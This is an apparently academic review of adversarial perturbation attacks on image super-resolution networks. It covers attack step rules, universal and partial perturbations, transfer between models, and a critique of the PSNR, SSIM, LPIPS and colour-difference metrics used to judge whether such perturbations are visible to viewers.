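This toy case makes ε/T look slightly worse than it is, since with 50 small steps it would also settle near 103. Its main weakness is probably that its steps add up to only ε, so a value that has drifted towards +ε because of a misleading early gradient can never reach −ε. Steps of ε/t add up to about 4.5ε over 50 rounds, which leaves plenty of room to change direction, and the late steps are still small enough for fine adjustment. The ε/T figures fit this account if LIIF's true limit was 4 levels, as its input PSNRs suggest. The typical change of 2.9 levels would then mean that about six steps in seven went the same way,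 so the attack mostly kept to the directions it had picked at the start.

One model on one test set is weak evidence for a general ranking, especially since ε/T did a lot of damage to EDSR. But a gap of almost 6 dB is large enough that a tester who tries only one rule could mistake a fragile model for a fairly robust one.

Research on classifiers mostly supports decreasing the step size during an attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) calls the fixed step suboptimal. Its attack starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set points. When progress stalls, it halves the step and restarts from the most damaging image so far. But Doldo and colleagues found that this attack often did no better than fixed steps and sometimes did worse. The choice may matter more in super-resolution, because an attack on a classifier is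 finished once the label is wrong, while an SR output can always get worse.

*PGD-Imp* (2024) uses unequal steps for the opposite purpose, to keep perturbations of classifier inputs hard to see. Its steps vary in size but always add up to ε. As with equal steps of ε/T, a value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction, so part of the limit tends to stay unused.

An attacker who cares only about damage does not need to use the whole limit. According to *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), taking the sign of the gradient works well on classifiers because it pushes many pixels to the limit. But the paper's alternative did more harm to the classifiers while pushing fewer pixels to the limit.

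### A loss that works at any enlargement

Choi and colleagues compute their loss from the complete SR output in every round. This takes a lot of computation for a model like LIIF, which computes each output pixel separately from its position. For a typical Set5 image of 84 × 78 pixels, the output has about 105,000 pixels at factor 4 and about 5.9 million at factor 30, and the attacker would have to compute all of them, with gradients, dozens of times.

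Huang and colleagues compute a sample instead. They divide the picture into blocks, one for each LR pixel, and pick four random positions in each block. The model predicts the colours at these positions from the clean image and from the changed one, and the loss is the L2 distance between the two sets of colours:

$$L_{SI} = \lVert \Psi(x, \Lambda) - \Psi(x_0, \Lambda) \rVert_2$$

Ψ is the model and Λ is the set of sampled positions. Each round takes about 26,000 predictions for the 84 × 78 image, whatever the enlargement factor. At factor 30, predicting the full output would take 225 times as many.

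The sample works across upscaling factors because LIIF represents the picture as one continuous function of position. Outputs at factors 2 and 30 come from evaluating that function at different spacings, so a perturbation that corrupts the function degrades both. On BSD100, a single set of perturbations gave output PSNRs between 16.6 and 17.9 dB at every factor from 2 to 30.

On four test sets, the sampled attack was never more than 0.8 dB weaker than an attack on the full output at each factor, and often only 0.1 to 0.3 dB weaker. The full-output attack ran out of memory at large factors on a 48 GB graphics card. Sampling one position per block was nearly as effective as sampling sixteen (17.07 dB against 16.52 dB at factor 4) and used a third of the memory.

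Huang and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, comparing only the features that LIIF extracts from the LR image, without predicting any colours. It worked less well, giving an output PSNR of 19.17 dB at factor 4. Choi and colleagues similarly found in their 2020 paper that attacking the internal features of fixed-factor models did less damage than attacking the output.

Huang and colleagues also measured very small enlargements. At a factor of 1.01, which adds about one pixel per side, the output PSNR was already 27.10 dB, a typical error of 11 levels. At 1.5 it was 19.15 dB. LIIF redraws the whole picture even when it barely enlarges it, which is enough to bring out the perturbation.

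### One perturbation for every picture

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Choi and colleagues also looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that damages any image. They replaced the loss for one image with the average loss over all 100 images of BSD100, and kept the same sign steps and limit. This requires images of the same size, so they cropped the centre of each.

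The universal pattern did slightly less damage than perturbations made for each image, and it changed the images slightly more. A gradient averaged over 100 images probably changes sign less often than the gradient for one image, which would let the pattern grow closer to the limit.

In one example, Choi and colleagues added a universal pattern with a limit of 4 levels to an LR image. They describe the result as hardly different from the original, but RCAN's output contained obvious artefacts. The same pattern also produced artefacts in RCAN's outputs for pictures from Set14, which they had not used to compute it.

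In the 2021 paper, Choi and colleagues limited universal attacks to 16 levels and all other attacks to 8. Doubling the limit lowers the minimum input PSNR by 6 dB. A universal attack's fixed pattern also can't adapt to the image, so it covers clear sky as readily as foliage. Someone who receives many images with the same pattern could average them to make it stand out.

In return, the attacker gains speed, because adding the finished pattern to a new picture requires no gradient computation or access to the model.

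### A perturbation in one region

For the partial attack, Choi and colleagues changed only a central rectangle, half as wide and half as high as the image, and measured the damage only outside it. The update is the same except that a mask sets the step to zero outside the rectangle.

The damage spread beyond the rectangle. A convolutional layer computes each position from its neighbours, so the disturbance spreads a little further with every layer, and a long way in networks with dozens or hundreds of layers. The partial attack did much less harm than the full one, and the models ranked in the same order. ESRGAN's output outside the rectangle fell below 30 dB on every test set at every limit, except on Set5 at 1 level. In another example, at 16 levels, a perturbation on the face in a portrait caused strong distortions around the edge of the face.

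The input PSNR makes this kind of attack look less visible than it is. The rectangle covers a quarter of the image, so if its values change by the same typical amount as before, the mean squared error over the whole image falls to a quarter and the PSNR rises by 6 dB. An image at 41.4 dB would score 47.4 dB, although the changed part looks exactly as it did. A fair report gives the PSNR of the changed region separately. The attacker does benefit from choosing where to put the perturbation, because a busy area can hide it while some of the damage falls on a plain area next to it.

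### Attacking a model the attacker does not have

An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. Choi and colleagues tested every pairing of their eight networks on BSD100 with a limit of 8 levels. The table gives the output PSNR in dB for some pairs. Where the two models are the same, the attacker had full access.

| Computed on | EDSR | RCAN | RRDB | ESRGAN | CARN-M |
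|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 16.14 | 25.82 | 23.57 | 16.26 | 37.74 |
| EDSR-baseline | 24.44 | 23.65 | 22.29 | 15.15 | 33.62 |
| RCAN | 30.57 | 15.89 | 29.74 | 18.94 | 40.46 |
| ESRGAN | 28.64 | 28.59 | 24.46 | 9.57 | 36.56 |
| CARN | 24.12 | 23.83 | 22.15 | 15.24 | 33.51 |

Every transferred perturbation did less damage than one computed on the target network, usually by 8 dB or more. Transferred perturbations damaged ESRGAN badly whatever their source, but hardly affected CARN-M. Those from the small networks EDSR-baseline and CARN transferred best, and those from RCAN transferred worst.

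Perturbations made on the small networks may transfer better partly because they are larger. The small networks are among the more robust models, and if attacks on robust models produce larger perturbations, those perturbations would do more damage to other models and be easier to see. Size can't be the whole explanation, because CARN-M is the most robust model of all and its perturbations transferred less well than CARN's.

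Huang and colleagues tried to improve transfer within the LIIF family by adding a second term to the loss that rewards large colour differences between each sampled position and a point right next to it. This puts more fine detail into the LR image, which is the hardest thing for these models to reconstruct. For perturbations computed on LIIF, the added term lowered the output PSNR on four related models by about half a decibel at factor 4. The input PSNR stayed practically the same, at 38.36 dB against 38.34, so the small gain added no distortion by that measure.

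Two methods that improve transfer between classifiers did poorly here. DIM, which randomly transforms the input during the search, failed even against LIIF itself, with an output PSNR of 33.14 dB at factor 4. This fits the earlier finding that shrinking a perturbed image by one pixel undoes much of the damage. ILA, which works on a network's intermediate features, lowered LIIF's output PSNR to 19.34 dB when it attacked LIIF directly, but the perturbations it computed on LTE, a close relative, left LIIF's output at 31.54 dB, compared with 25.17 dB for Huang and colleagues' own method.

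Transferring an attack to an unknown model does not change the perturbed LR image, so at a fixed limit the attack does less damage but is no more visible. To recover the lost damage, the attacker would have to raise the limit. The pairings above cover only a limit of 8 levels, so they don't show how much more visible a perturbation must become to harm an unknown model as badly as a known one.

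## Measuring the distortion with image metrics

Papers on attacks against super-resolution usually argue that a perturbation is invisible by citing the input PSNR and a rule of thumb that two images look the same above a certain number of decibels.

### Where the 30 dB rule came from

Choi and colleagues cite a 2011 conference paper by Rong Huang and Kouichi Sakurai for the rule that images above 30 dB look identical. Huang and colleagues, an unrelated group, repeat the rule six years after Choi and colleagues and cite the same paper, so both rely on a single source.

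The 2011 method compresses and encrypts an image together using compressive sensing, which rebuilds a signal from far fewer measurements than ordinary sampling needs. According to Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Circulate Matrix and Compression Sensing Based Multi-Level Image Encryption*, the method projects the image into a space with fewer dimensions, using a chaotic number sequence and a shuffling step to build the measurements. *Simultaneous Compression and Encryption of Video Sequences Based on 3D-CS and 3D-DFrRT* (2017) describes a method, probably the same one, that withstands lost packets and malicious cropping.

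In image encryption work, PSNR measures how closely the decrypted picture matches the original. An encryption paper is unlikely to include an experiment on human vision, and neither of the attack papers that cite it mentions viewer tests supporting the 30 dB figure. Even if 30 dB were a fair standard for decrypted pictures, it might not suit attacks. A picture rebuilt from too few measurements mostly loses fine detail, so its errors are mostly around edges and texture, where they are hard to see. A sign-based attack also changes smooth areas, where errors are easier to see.

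A PSNR of 30 dB also allows a typical error of 8 levels, which is a lot for a smooth area. Later in the same paper, Huang and colleagues call PSNR "only weakly related to human perception".

*RefSR-Adv*, the attack on reference photographs, requires more than 35 dB, a typical error of at most 4.5 levels. It states that perturbations above this threshold remain imperceptible, but cites no source for the number and reports no viewing test. On one test set, its attacks on four models all exceeded 35 dB with a limit of 8/255. With a limit of 16/255 they reached only 31.0 to 32.1 dB, which would still pass a threshold of 30 dB.

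The two rules also give different results for a published attack on LR images. Huang and colleagues' perturbed inputs for CiaoSR scored between 32.4 and 32.8 dB, so they count as looking identical to the originals under one rule but not the other. These papers don't show which rule is more accurate.

### Three changes with the same PSNR

No better threshold would rescue the rule, because one PSNR can describe a visible change and an invisible one. Take a 120 × 80 pixel LR image that shows nothing but flat grey sky at level 180, and change it in three ways:

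- Brighten the whole image by 2 levels.
- Add fine noise, with neighbouring pixels alternately 2 levels up and 2 levels down.
- Brighten one patch of 30 × 20 pixels by 8 levels and leave the rest alone.

The mean squared error is 4 in each case, including the patch, which has a squared error of 64 over a sixteenth of the image. All three images therefore have a PSNR of 42.1 dB, slightly higher than the 41.4 dB that Choi and colleagues measured for EDSR, and are within an L∞ limit of 8 levels.

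Most people would miss the overall brightening unless they could switch between the two versions. At normal size, the eye blends the alternating pixels into the original grey. The patch appears as a pale rectangle in an empty sky.

The table adds two measures described below, structural similarity (SSIM) and colour difference (ΔE).

| Change | PSNR (dB) | Average SSIM | Average ΔE | Largest ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
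| Whole image, 2 levels brighter | 42.1 | 0.9999 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fine noise, 2 levels up or down | 42.1 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One patch, 8 levels brighter | 42.1 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 2.9 |

The pale rectangle is less distorted than the invisible noise by average SSIM, and the least distorted of the three by average colour difference. It is the worst of the three only by maximum colour difference.

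### Structural similarity

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time, on the idea that people judge a picture by its local structure more than by single pixel values. The standard version works as follows:

1. Centre a window of 11 × 11 pixels on one pixel, and give pixels near the centre more weight.
2. Inside the window, compute the mean (μ) and variance (σ²) of each image, and the covariance (σ with both subscripts) between them.
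3. Combine these into one score for the window.
4. Repeat for every pixel and average the scores.

The score for clean window x and changed window y is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

For 8-bit images, C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5. They keep the fractions stable when a window is black or perfectly flat.

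The left fraction compares brightness and the right one compares contrast and structure. When the whole sky gets 2 levels brighter, the variances don't change, so the right fraction stays at 1 and the left one drops by less than a ten-thousandth. The fine noise doesn't change the mean but gives a flat window a variance of 4, which lowers the right fraction to 58.5/62.5, or 0.94.

SSIM drops to about 0.80 in windows on the rectangle's border, because they contain two brightness levels where the clean image has one. Few windows lie on the border, though, and those inside the patch score 0.999, so the average hardly changes. A map of the local scores would clearly show the outline.

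SSIM takes account of texture. If the clean window has a variance of 400, as foliage might, the same fine noise scores 0.995 instead of 0.94. This is reasonable because texture hides noise. SSIM is weaker on overall shifts and on colour. Brightening the flat sky by 20 levels still gives 0.994, although the PSNR is only 22.1 dB. Much software also converts the pictures to grey first, so a colour tint that leaves the grey value unchanged does not affect the score.

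Neither Choi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues give SSIM scores for their attacked LR images, but *RefSR-Adv* gives them for its perturbed reference photographs. The table shows its results for TTSR, a transformer-based model, on a test set of 126 image groups.

| Stated limit | PSNR of the changed image (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.52 | 0.991 |
| 4/255 | 40.93 | 0.970 |
| 8/255 | 35.71 | 0.914 |
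| 16/255 | 30.99 | 0.802 |

With a limit of 16/255, the changed photograph would count as visually identical to the original under the 30 dB rule, although its SSIM is only 0.80. SSIM has no agreed cut-off either, so this score does not prove that people would notice the change, but it is a reason to doubt that the two images look identical.

These scores come from high-resolution reference photographs. LR images are much smaller, and this affects SSIM in two ways.

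At factor 4, an 11-pixel SSIM window on the LR image covers as much of the scene as 44 pixels of the full-size photograph. It is therefore more likely to include an edge, whose variance is much larger than that of the noise. Noise of 8 levels up or down scores 0.48 on flat sky, but 0.97 when the window is centred on a roofline where sky and roof differ by 60 levels. A narrow strip of sky above a roof can therefore be visibly speckled and still score well.

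The border also matters more in small images. Some programs use only windows that fit entirely inside the image. In an average Set5 image of 84 × 78 pixels, 23% of the pixels are then never at the centre of a window, compared with 3% in a 600 × 600 image. The multi-scale version of SSIM, which repeats the comparison on progressively halved copies, hardly works here because after four halvings the Set5 image is about 5 pixels on each side, smaller than the window.

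### LPIPS

LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from the two images. The network, usually AlexNet or VGG, has learned to classify photographs, and its internal features respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. The steps are:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the features at five layers.
2. At every position in a layer, scale the list of features to length 1.
3. Subtract the two lists, multiply each feature by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
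4. Average over the positions in each layer, and add the five averages.

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here ŷ stands for the scaled features, w for the weights, and H and W for the height and width of layer l. The LPIPS weights were fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked more like the original.

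LPIPS detects blur, false texture and broken outlines, which PSNR treats like any other error, so LPIPS is well suited to judging SR outputs. It tends to respond weakly to a slight overall brightening. Like SSIM, it averages over the image, so a small blemish in a large picture has little effect on the score.

Huang and colleagues used LPIPS to measure the distortion in their attacked low-resolution images from BSD100, which average 89 × 110 pixels. Their stated perturbation limit was 8/255.

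| Attacked model | Input PSNR (dB) | LPIPS of the LR image | LPIPS of the SR output, factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIIF | 38.36 | 0.037 | 0.578 |
| LTE | 38.49 | 0.042 | 0.585 |
| CiaoSR | 32.80 | 0.118 | 0.669 |

The changed LR images are far closer to their originals than the ruined outputs are to theirs, and Huang and colleagues take this as support for invisibility. But a change could be visible and still be much smaller than the damage to the outputs. Huang and colleagues give no LPIPS value below which people stop noticing changes, and the field has not agreed on one.

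The LPIPS scores also add less to PSNR than they seem to. LPIPS squares the feature differences, so a perturbation twice as large can score up to four times as high. The mean squared error for CiaoSR is 3.6 times that for LIIF, and its LPIPS is 3.2 times as high, about what the difference in size alone would produce. The comparison between LTE and LIIF is more informative. LTE's images have a slightly higher PSNR but a worse LPIPS, so its perturbations may be arranged in a way that changes the LPIPS network's features more. However, the gap is small, and three models are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

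In small images, the deeper layers have few positions to average over. AlexNet's first layer moves across the image 4 pixels at a time, and two later steps each roughly halve the width and height. For an 89 × 110 image, the five layers have 21 × 26, 10 × 12, 4 × 5, 4 × 5 and 4 × 5 positions. The last three averages therefore cover 20 positions each, compared with 1,296 for a 600 × 600 image. Each position in the last layer draws on an area 163 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, and the network fills the missing part with zeros.

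This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the patches that people compared when the weights were fitted were only 64 × 64 pixels, so there is some reason to expect LPIPS to work at this size. Problems arise when people compare scores from small and large images, or enlarge the LR image before scoring it, which changes the score.

The LPIPS score also depends on the choice of network and the pixel scale. Huang and colleagues report scores without naming the network they used. The usual LPIPS software expects values from −1 to 1, so giving it values from 0 to 1 halves the perturbation and usually lowers the score.

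### Colour difference

Under a limit of 8 levels, a mid-grey pixel can become slightly lighter or take on a magenta tint, and PSNR is 30.07 dB in both cases. Colour-difference measures can distinguish the two changes because they use a colour space where equal distances are meant to look equally large.

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published the simplest formula still in wide use in 1976. Software first undoes the brightness curve built into ordinary image files and converts red, green and blue into three standard quantities, X, Y and Z, where Y is luminance. It then divides each by its value for white and computes

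$$L^* = 116\,f(Y) - 16 \qquad a^* = 500\,[f(X) - f(Y)] \qquad b^* = 200\,[f(Y) - f(Z)]$$

where f is the cube root, except for very dark colours. L* is lightness from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Changing a grey pixel from level 128 to 136 gives a ΔE of 3.1. Raising its red and blue to 136 and lowering its green to 120 instead gives 11.3. Both changes exceed the usual just noticeable difference for this formula, about 2.3, but the tint's ΔE is almost five times that threshold.

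Super-resolution papers often compute PSNR on brightness alone, using a weighted sum of 0.299 red, 0.587 green and 0.114 blue. This ranks the two changes in the example in the wrong order. The magenta tint changes the sum by only 1.4 levels, so its PSNR rises to 45.3 dB, while the lighter grey stays at 30.07 dB. PSNR on the input should therefore be computed over all three colour channels.

The 1976 formula exaggerates differences between strong colours, and the CIE replaced it with more elaborate ones in 1994 and 2000. People often take a difference of about 1 under the 2000 formula as just noticeable. On the two near-grey examples, the 2000 formula gives 2.9 and 11.4, almost the same as the 1976 formula, but on a vivid blue or red the two can give very different values. A ΔE value reported without its formula therefore has no clear threshold.

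The colour difference calculation treats each pixel separately, so it ignores how the changes are arranged. Shuffling the changes among the pixels of a flat sky could turn fine noise into a solid patch, but the average and largest differences would stay the same. Small images cause no difficulty because the calculation has no windows or layers. The threshold is the weak point, because it applies to areas of colour large enough to compare side by side, and a single pixel at normal size is much smaller.

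### The "JND" column

Huang and colleagues also published a column headed "JND" for attacked LR images from BSD100, and explained that higher values mean easier detection. A just noticeable difference is a threshold and can't grow with the attack, so the column must hold some measure of difference instead. The typical changes in the table's middle column follow from their input PSNRs.

| Stated limit | Typical change (levels) | Published "JND" value |
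|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.47 | 1.13 |
| 2/255 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 4/255 | 1.65 | 2.20 |
| 8/255 | 3.08 | 3.81 |
| 16/255 | 6.03 | 7.12 |

They name no formula. The column's two references are the Wikipedia articles on colour difference, which covers several formulas, and on the just noticeable difference. The values are the right size for an average ΔE. Near mid-grey, changing each colour by one level up or down at random gives a ΔE of about 1 by the 1976 formula, and the last two rows of the column work out at about 1.2 per level. If the entries were multiples of the 2.3 threshold instead, 3.81 would mean a ΔE of 8.8, but a change of 3 levels per colour can't produce more than about 4.3 near mid-grey.

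The size of the values doesn't show which formula was used, because the 1976 and 2000 versions nearly agree on greyish colours. But their thresholds differ, so the choice greatly changes what the column means. With the 1976 formula, whose threshold is 2.3, limits up to 4/255 give values just under the threshold, and 8/255 gives 1.7 times it. With the 2000 formula, whose threshold is about 1, every row is over the threshold, including one where the typical change is less than half a level.

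That top row is suspicious in any case, because going from 1/255 to 2/255 nearly doubles the typical change but raises the column's value by only 22%. All five entries are within about 5% of √(1 + 1.4e²), where e is the typical change in levels. If this formula is right, the value would be about 1 even for an image with no perturbation. Rounding somewhere in the colour calculation could cause this, though only the code could confirm it. The smaller entries would then be poor measures of the attack's effect, while the larger ones would be nearly unaffected.

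The larger entries cast doubt on the claim that the images look identical. At 8/255, the setting for most of Huang and colleagues' results, their reported colour difference of 3.81 is above the usual 1976 threshold. If LIIF's pixel scale halved the limit, as its input PSNRs suggest, that value belongs to a limit of 4 levels, and a true limit of 8 would give about 7.1, three times the threshold. These values don't prove that people would see the perturbation, because fine speckle is harder to see than a large area with the same colour difference, but they mean the column can't be used as evidence that the perturbation is invisible.

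Huang and colleagues added a term to the loss to improve transfer, and this term puts more fine detail into the LR image. With a limit of ε = 8/255, the share of high-frequency content rose from 34.63% to 34.96%, compared with 32.03% in the clean images, while the "JND" value went from 3.81 to 3.79. They infer that high-frequency content is basically unrelated to imperceptibility and that ε alone determines how imperceptible an attack is.

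A per-pixel colour difference cannot support this, because it does not depend on how the changes are arranged. In the grey-sky example, whole-image brightening and fine noise both average 0.74. The increase is so small that the extra detail may well make no difference to viewers, but the column could not have shown a difference if there were one. The value of ε alone also does not determine the size of the perturbation, which varied with the step rule in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

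### Which figures to report together

PSNR computed from the saved files is still worth reporting because it measures the overall size of the perturbation and readers can check it against the floor.

Colour difference can distinguish distortions that PSNR can't, provided the report names the formula and gives more than the average. The 95th percentile, the value that 5% of pixels reach or exceed, is a good choice. In the grey-sky example, the patch covers 6% of the image and gives a 95th percentile of 2.9, but an average of 0.18. The maximum also works there, but in a real image it may come from one odd pixel.

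SSIM compares images window by window, and the lowest few per cent of its window scores are more useful than the average. In low-resolution images, smooth areas are worth checking separately, because windows that overlap an edge can hide a good deal of noise. A difference image, with the changes multiplied by about ten, is easy to make and can reveal a rectangular patch of changes that averaged scores miss.

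LPIPS ranks last among these measures for images about 100 pixels wide. It may detect a disturbing texture that the other measures understate, but its scores mean little alone. It helps to report the attack's LPIPS and SSIM next to those of random noise added to the same clean images and scaled to the same input PSNR. If the attack scores much worse than the noise, its pattern worsens the score more than its size would suggest.

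Each of these figures should also be reported for the worst image in the set. Choi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report averages over up to 100 images, and a set that averages 38 dB can include a few images well below that.

A metric that limits the attack can't also serve as evidence that the attack is invisible. Suppose a tester only requires an SSIM of at least 0.99. Brightening the flat sky by 20 levels passes, with an SSIM of 0.994, a PSNR of 22.1 dB and a ΔE of 7.3, and any search that gains from such a shift will find it. Reporting "SSIM above 0.99" afterwards only confirms that the software enforced the limit. Similarly, an L∞ limit of 8 levels guarantees a PSNR above 30 dB, so reporting that PSNR adds no evidence.

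LPIPS has an extra weakness as a distortion limit because it is itself a neural network. An attacker with access to its gradients can look for visible changes that barely raise the LPIPS score.

The distortion should therefore be measured with a metric that played no part in the search and is built on a different principle. For an attack with an L2 limit, PSNR adds nothing because it is the same quantity in decibels, but colour difference or LPIPS could reveal something new. A tester who tries twenty settings and publishes the one with the best LPIPS may have unintentionally selected for LPIPS, and needs another measure, or some viewers, to check the result.

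## Why the same change can be seen in one setting and missed in another

None of these measures depends on how large the image looks, how bright the screen is or how long someone studies it. A perturbed preview can look clean at its normal size and speckled when a customer zooms in, even though its pixel values, and therefore its scores, are unchanged.

### How fine and how faint a pattern can be

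Vision scientists usually test sight with gratings, which are patterns of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A grating's contrast compares the luminance (the physical brightness) of its light and dark stripes:

$$C = \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} + L_{\min}}$$

The fineness of a striped pattern is the number of cycles, each one light and one dark stripe, per degree of the viewer's field of view. A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. The threshold is the faintest contrast a person can detect, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold.

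People are most sensitive to gratings of around 4 cycles per degree, according to *Contrast sensitivity in images of natural scenes* (Triantaphillidou, Jarvis and colleagues, 2019). The eye's optics blur finer stripes. Coarser stripes also produce a weak signal, probably because nerve cells respond to differences between neighbouring areas, and these are small when the change is very gradual.

Ahumada and Watson, in *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*, describe the curve with a short formula, where f is in cycles per degree:

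$$S(f) \propto e^{-f/7.4} - 0.85\,e^{-(f/1.9)^2}$$

Contrast sensitivity peaks at about 3.2 cycles per degree. Above 5 cycles per degree, it roughly halves with every additional 5. The model predicted the average thresholds of 16 people with a typical error below 1 dB, or 12%.

### Enlarging the image four times

Take a 120 × 80 LR image of plain mid-grey, level 128. Raise every other column by 8 levels and lower the columns between by 8. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, luminance grows as the pixel value to the power 2.2, so the contrast is

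$$C = \frac{136^{2.2} - 120^{2.2}}{136^{2.2} + 120^{2.2}} \approx 14\%$$

A change of 1 level up and down gives about 1.7%.

At a viewing distance where 60 pixels span one degree, the image is 2 degrees wide, about a thumb's width at arm's length, and the stripes have 30 cycles per degree. Few people would inspect so small an image without zooming in. Enlarging it four times, by turning each pixel into a 4 × 4 block, lowers the stripes to 7.5 cycles per degree, where Ahumada and Watson's formula gives 21 times the sensitivity it gives at 30.

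Calculating thresholds from this requires a pattern size and a viewing time. Ahumada and Watson multiply squared contrast by area and duration, and give less weight to parts of the pattern away from the centre of gaze. For a large pattern shown for half a second, as in ModelFest, a joint project to define a standard observer, the contrast threshold calculated from their figures is about 32% at 30 cycles per degree and 1.5% at 7.5.

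Stripes with hard edges are slightly easier to see than smooth ones of the same contrast. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, explain that a hard-edged grating contains a smooth one 4/π, or 1.27, times as strong, and that at high frequencies people see only this smooth part. The 8-level stripes therefore act like a smooth grating of 17%. At normal size that is about half the threshold, so a viewer would probably see plain grey. After enlargement it is 11 times the threshold, and even a 1-level change is just visible.

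The table gives the smallest visible change on flat mid-grey, calculated in the same way. The last column is for noise instead of stripes, with each pixel randomly made lighter or darker by the same amount.

| Viewing arrangement | Stripes, cycles per degree | Smallest visible stripes (levels) | Smallest visible noise (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with 0.27 mm pixels, 60 cm away | 19 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
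| 60 pixels per degree | 30 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 13-inch tablet, 35 cm away | 32.5 | 21 | 1.8 |
| 60 pixels per degree, enlarged 2 times | 15 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 60 pixels per degree, enlarged 4 times | 7.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On an ordinary desktop monitor, stripes well within a limit of 8 levels are visible without zooming. Moving closer has the same effect as enlarging the image, since halving the distance halves the cycles per degree. For a viewer at 60 pixels per degree, zooming beyond about nine times doesn't make the stripes easier to see, because they have already reached the peak of the contrast sensitivity curve.

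Choi and colleagues printed their clean and attacked input images at twice their size and saw no obvious difference at a distortion limit of 8/255. They give no viewing distance, and readers of a PDF choose the size at which they view it, so another reader could see a difference in the same figure.

### How far the example carries

Alternating stripes are nearly the finest pattern an image can hold, while a real perturbation mixes fine and coarse patterns. Random noise is closer to what an attack produces. Some neighbouring pixels change in the same direction by chance, forming small clumps coarse enough to see at normal size. Noise therefore becomes visible at only 1.6 levels, compared with 15 for stripes, and enlarging the image four times makes noise about three times easier to see, compared with 21 times for stripes. A checkerboard is harder to see than stripes because its pattern runs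 diagonally at 42 cycles per degree, and people see diagonal patterns less well than upright ones.

The thresholds also depend on the formula used. Barten's formula, which appears in Triantaphillidou and colleagues' paper, models the eye's optics and internal noise. With its standard constants, a steady pattern and a fairly bright screen, it gives thresholds for seeing stripes that are seven to ten times lower than those in the table. At 60 pixels per degree, the threshold is 1.6 levels instead of 15, so by this formula the 8-level stripes would be visible at normal size.

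Some of this gap must come from the conditions, since ModelFest observers saw the patterns for half a second on a dimmer background. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk slid a monitor along rails to change its resolution smoothly, and found that 18 people could detect black and white stripes up to 47 cycles per degree on average. This falls between the limits given by Ahumada and Watson's formula, about 40, and Barten's, about 52. It corresponds to 94 pixels per degree, above the 60 commonly believed to be the limit of human vision, and some people reached 120.

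The effect of enlargement is more certain than any single visibility threshold. Enlarging the image so that the stripes go from 30 to 7.5 cycles per degree makes them about 15 times easier to see by Barten's formula and 21 times by Ahumada and Watson's.

Most photo viewers enlarge smoothly instead of repeating pixels, which blurs the stripes. At four times enlargement, bicubic interpolation keeps about three quarters of the stripes' strength, and bilinear interpolation, a simpler average, keeps about three fifths. To be visible, the stripes then need a strength of 0.9 levels with bicubic interpolation and 1.2 with bilinear, instead of 0.7.

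### Texture and edges

Flat grey is the hardest place to hide anything. In a photograph, texture raises the threshold for changes of similar fineness, an effect called masking. Triantaphillidou and colleagues measured it by fading one band of detail in and out of three photographs until trained viewers could just tell the difference. Their results fit the equation

$$c_{\text{photo}}^2 = c_{\text{flat}}^2 + K\,c_{\text{texture}}^2$$

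where c_flat is the threshold on plain grey, c_texture is the photograph's own contrast in the same band, and K lies between 0.015 and 0.025. They measured contrast as the standard deviation of luminance divided by its mean. When the texture is strong, the threshold settles at about a seventh of the texture's contrast.

For the enlarged stripes, a texture with 20% contrast raises the smallest visible change from 0.7 to about 2 levels. Enlarging the picture further would not weaken this effect, because the texture grows along with the stripes. At normal size, texture hardly affects the visibility of such fine stripes, since blur in the eye already hides them.

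In their model, detail hides a change only if the two are within about a factor of two in fineness, so the broad outline of a hill does little to hide pixel-sized speckle. The equation also uses the contrast of the whole picture, so it would overstate how well a photograph of trees hides speckle in the strip of sky above them. Avoiding this error requires the contrast around each point. Karpenko, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Human Vision Constrained Super-Resolution*, compute this local contrast to decide where a super-resolution model can skip computation without anyone noticing. They point out that people are less likely to notice a loss of sharpness in dense texture than at an isolated strong edge.

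*Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks* (Quan, 2020) separates smooth areas, edges and texture for the same reason, and distinguishes edges from texture by how dense the nearby detail is. In one example, a photograph of a squirrel was attacked in two ways to fool a classifier. The version with the smaller L2 distortion (0.00028 against 0.00078) had a visible discoloured patch on the squirrel's neck.

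A limit of 8/255 is the same everywhere in the image, although the same change is easier to see in some places than in others. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection and instead scales its image changes with a map of just noticeable differences. A sign-based attack changes sky and foliage by equal steps, so whether anyone notices depends on the smoothest part of the picture.

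### Colour

People see fine patterns of colour less well than fine patterns of light and dark, and how much less depends on the colours. In the sliding-monitor experiment, the limits were 47 cycles per degree for black and white, 44.5 for red and green, and 26.5 for yellow and violet. At 60 pixels per degree, a yellow-violet pattern that alternates pixel by pixel has 30 cycles per degree, which is too fine for the average viewer to see even at full strength. The red-green limit is surprisingly close to the black-and-white one, perhaps because Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk did not adjust the colours to look equally bright to each person, so some viewers may have detected a brightness difference.

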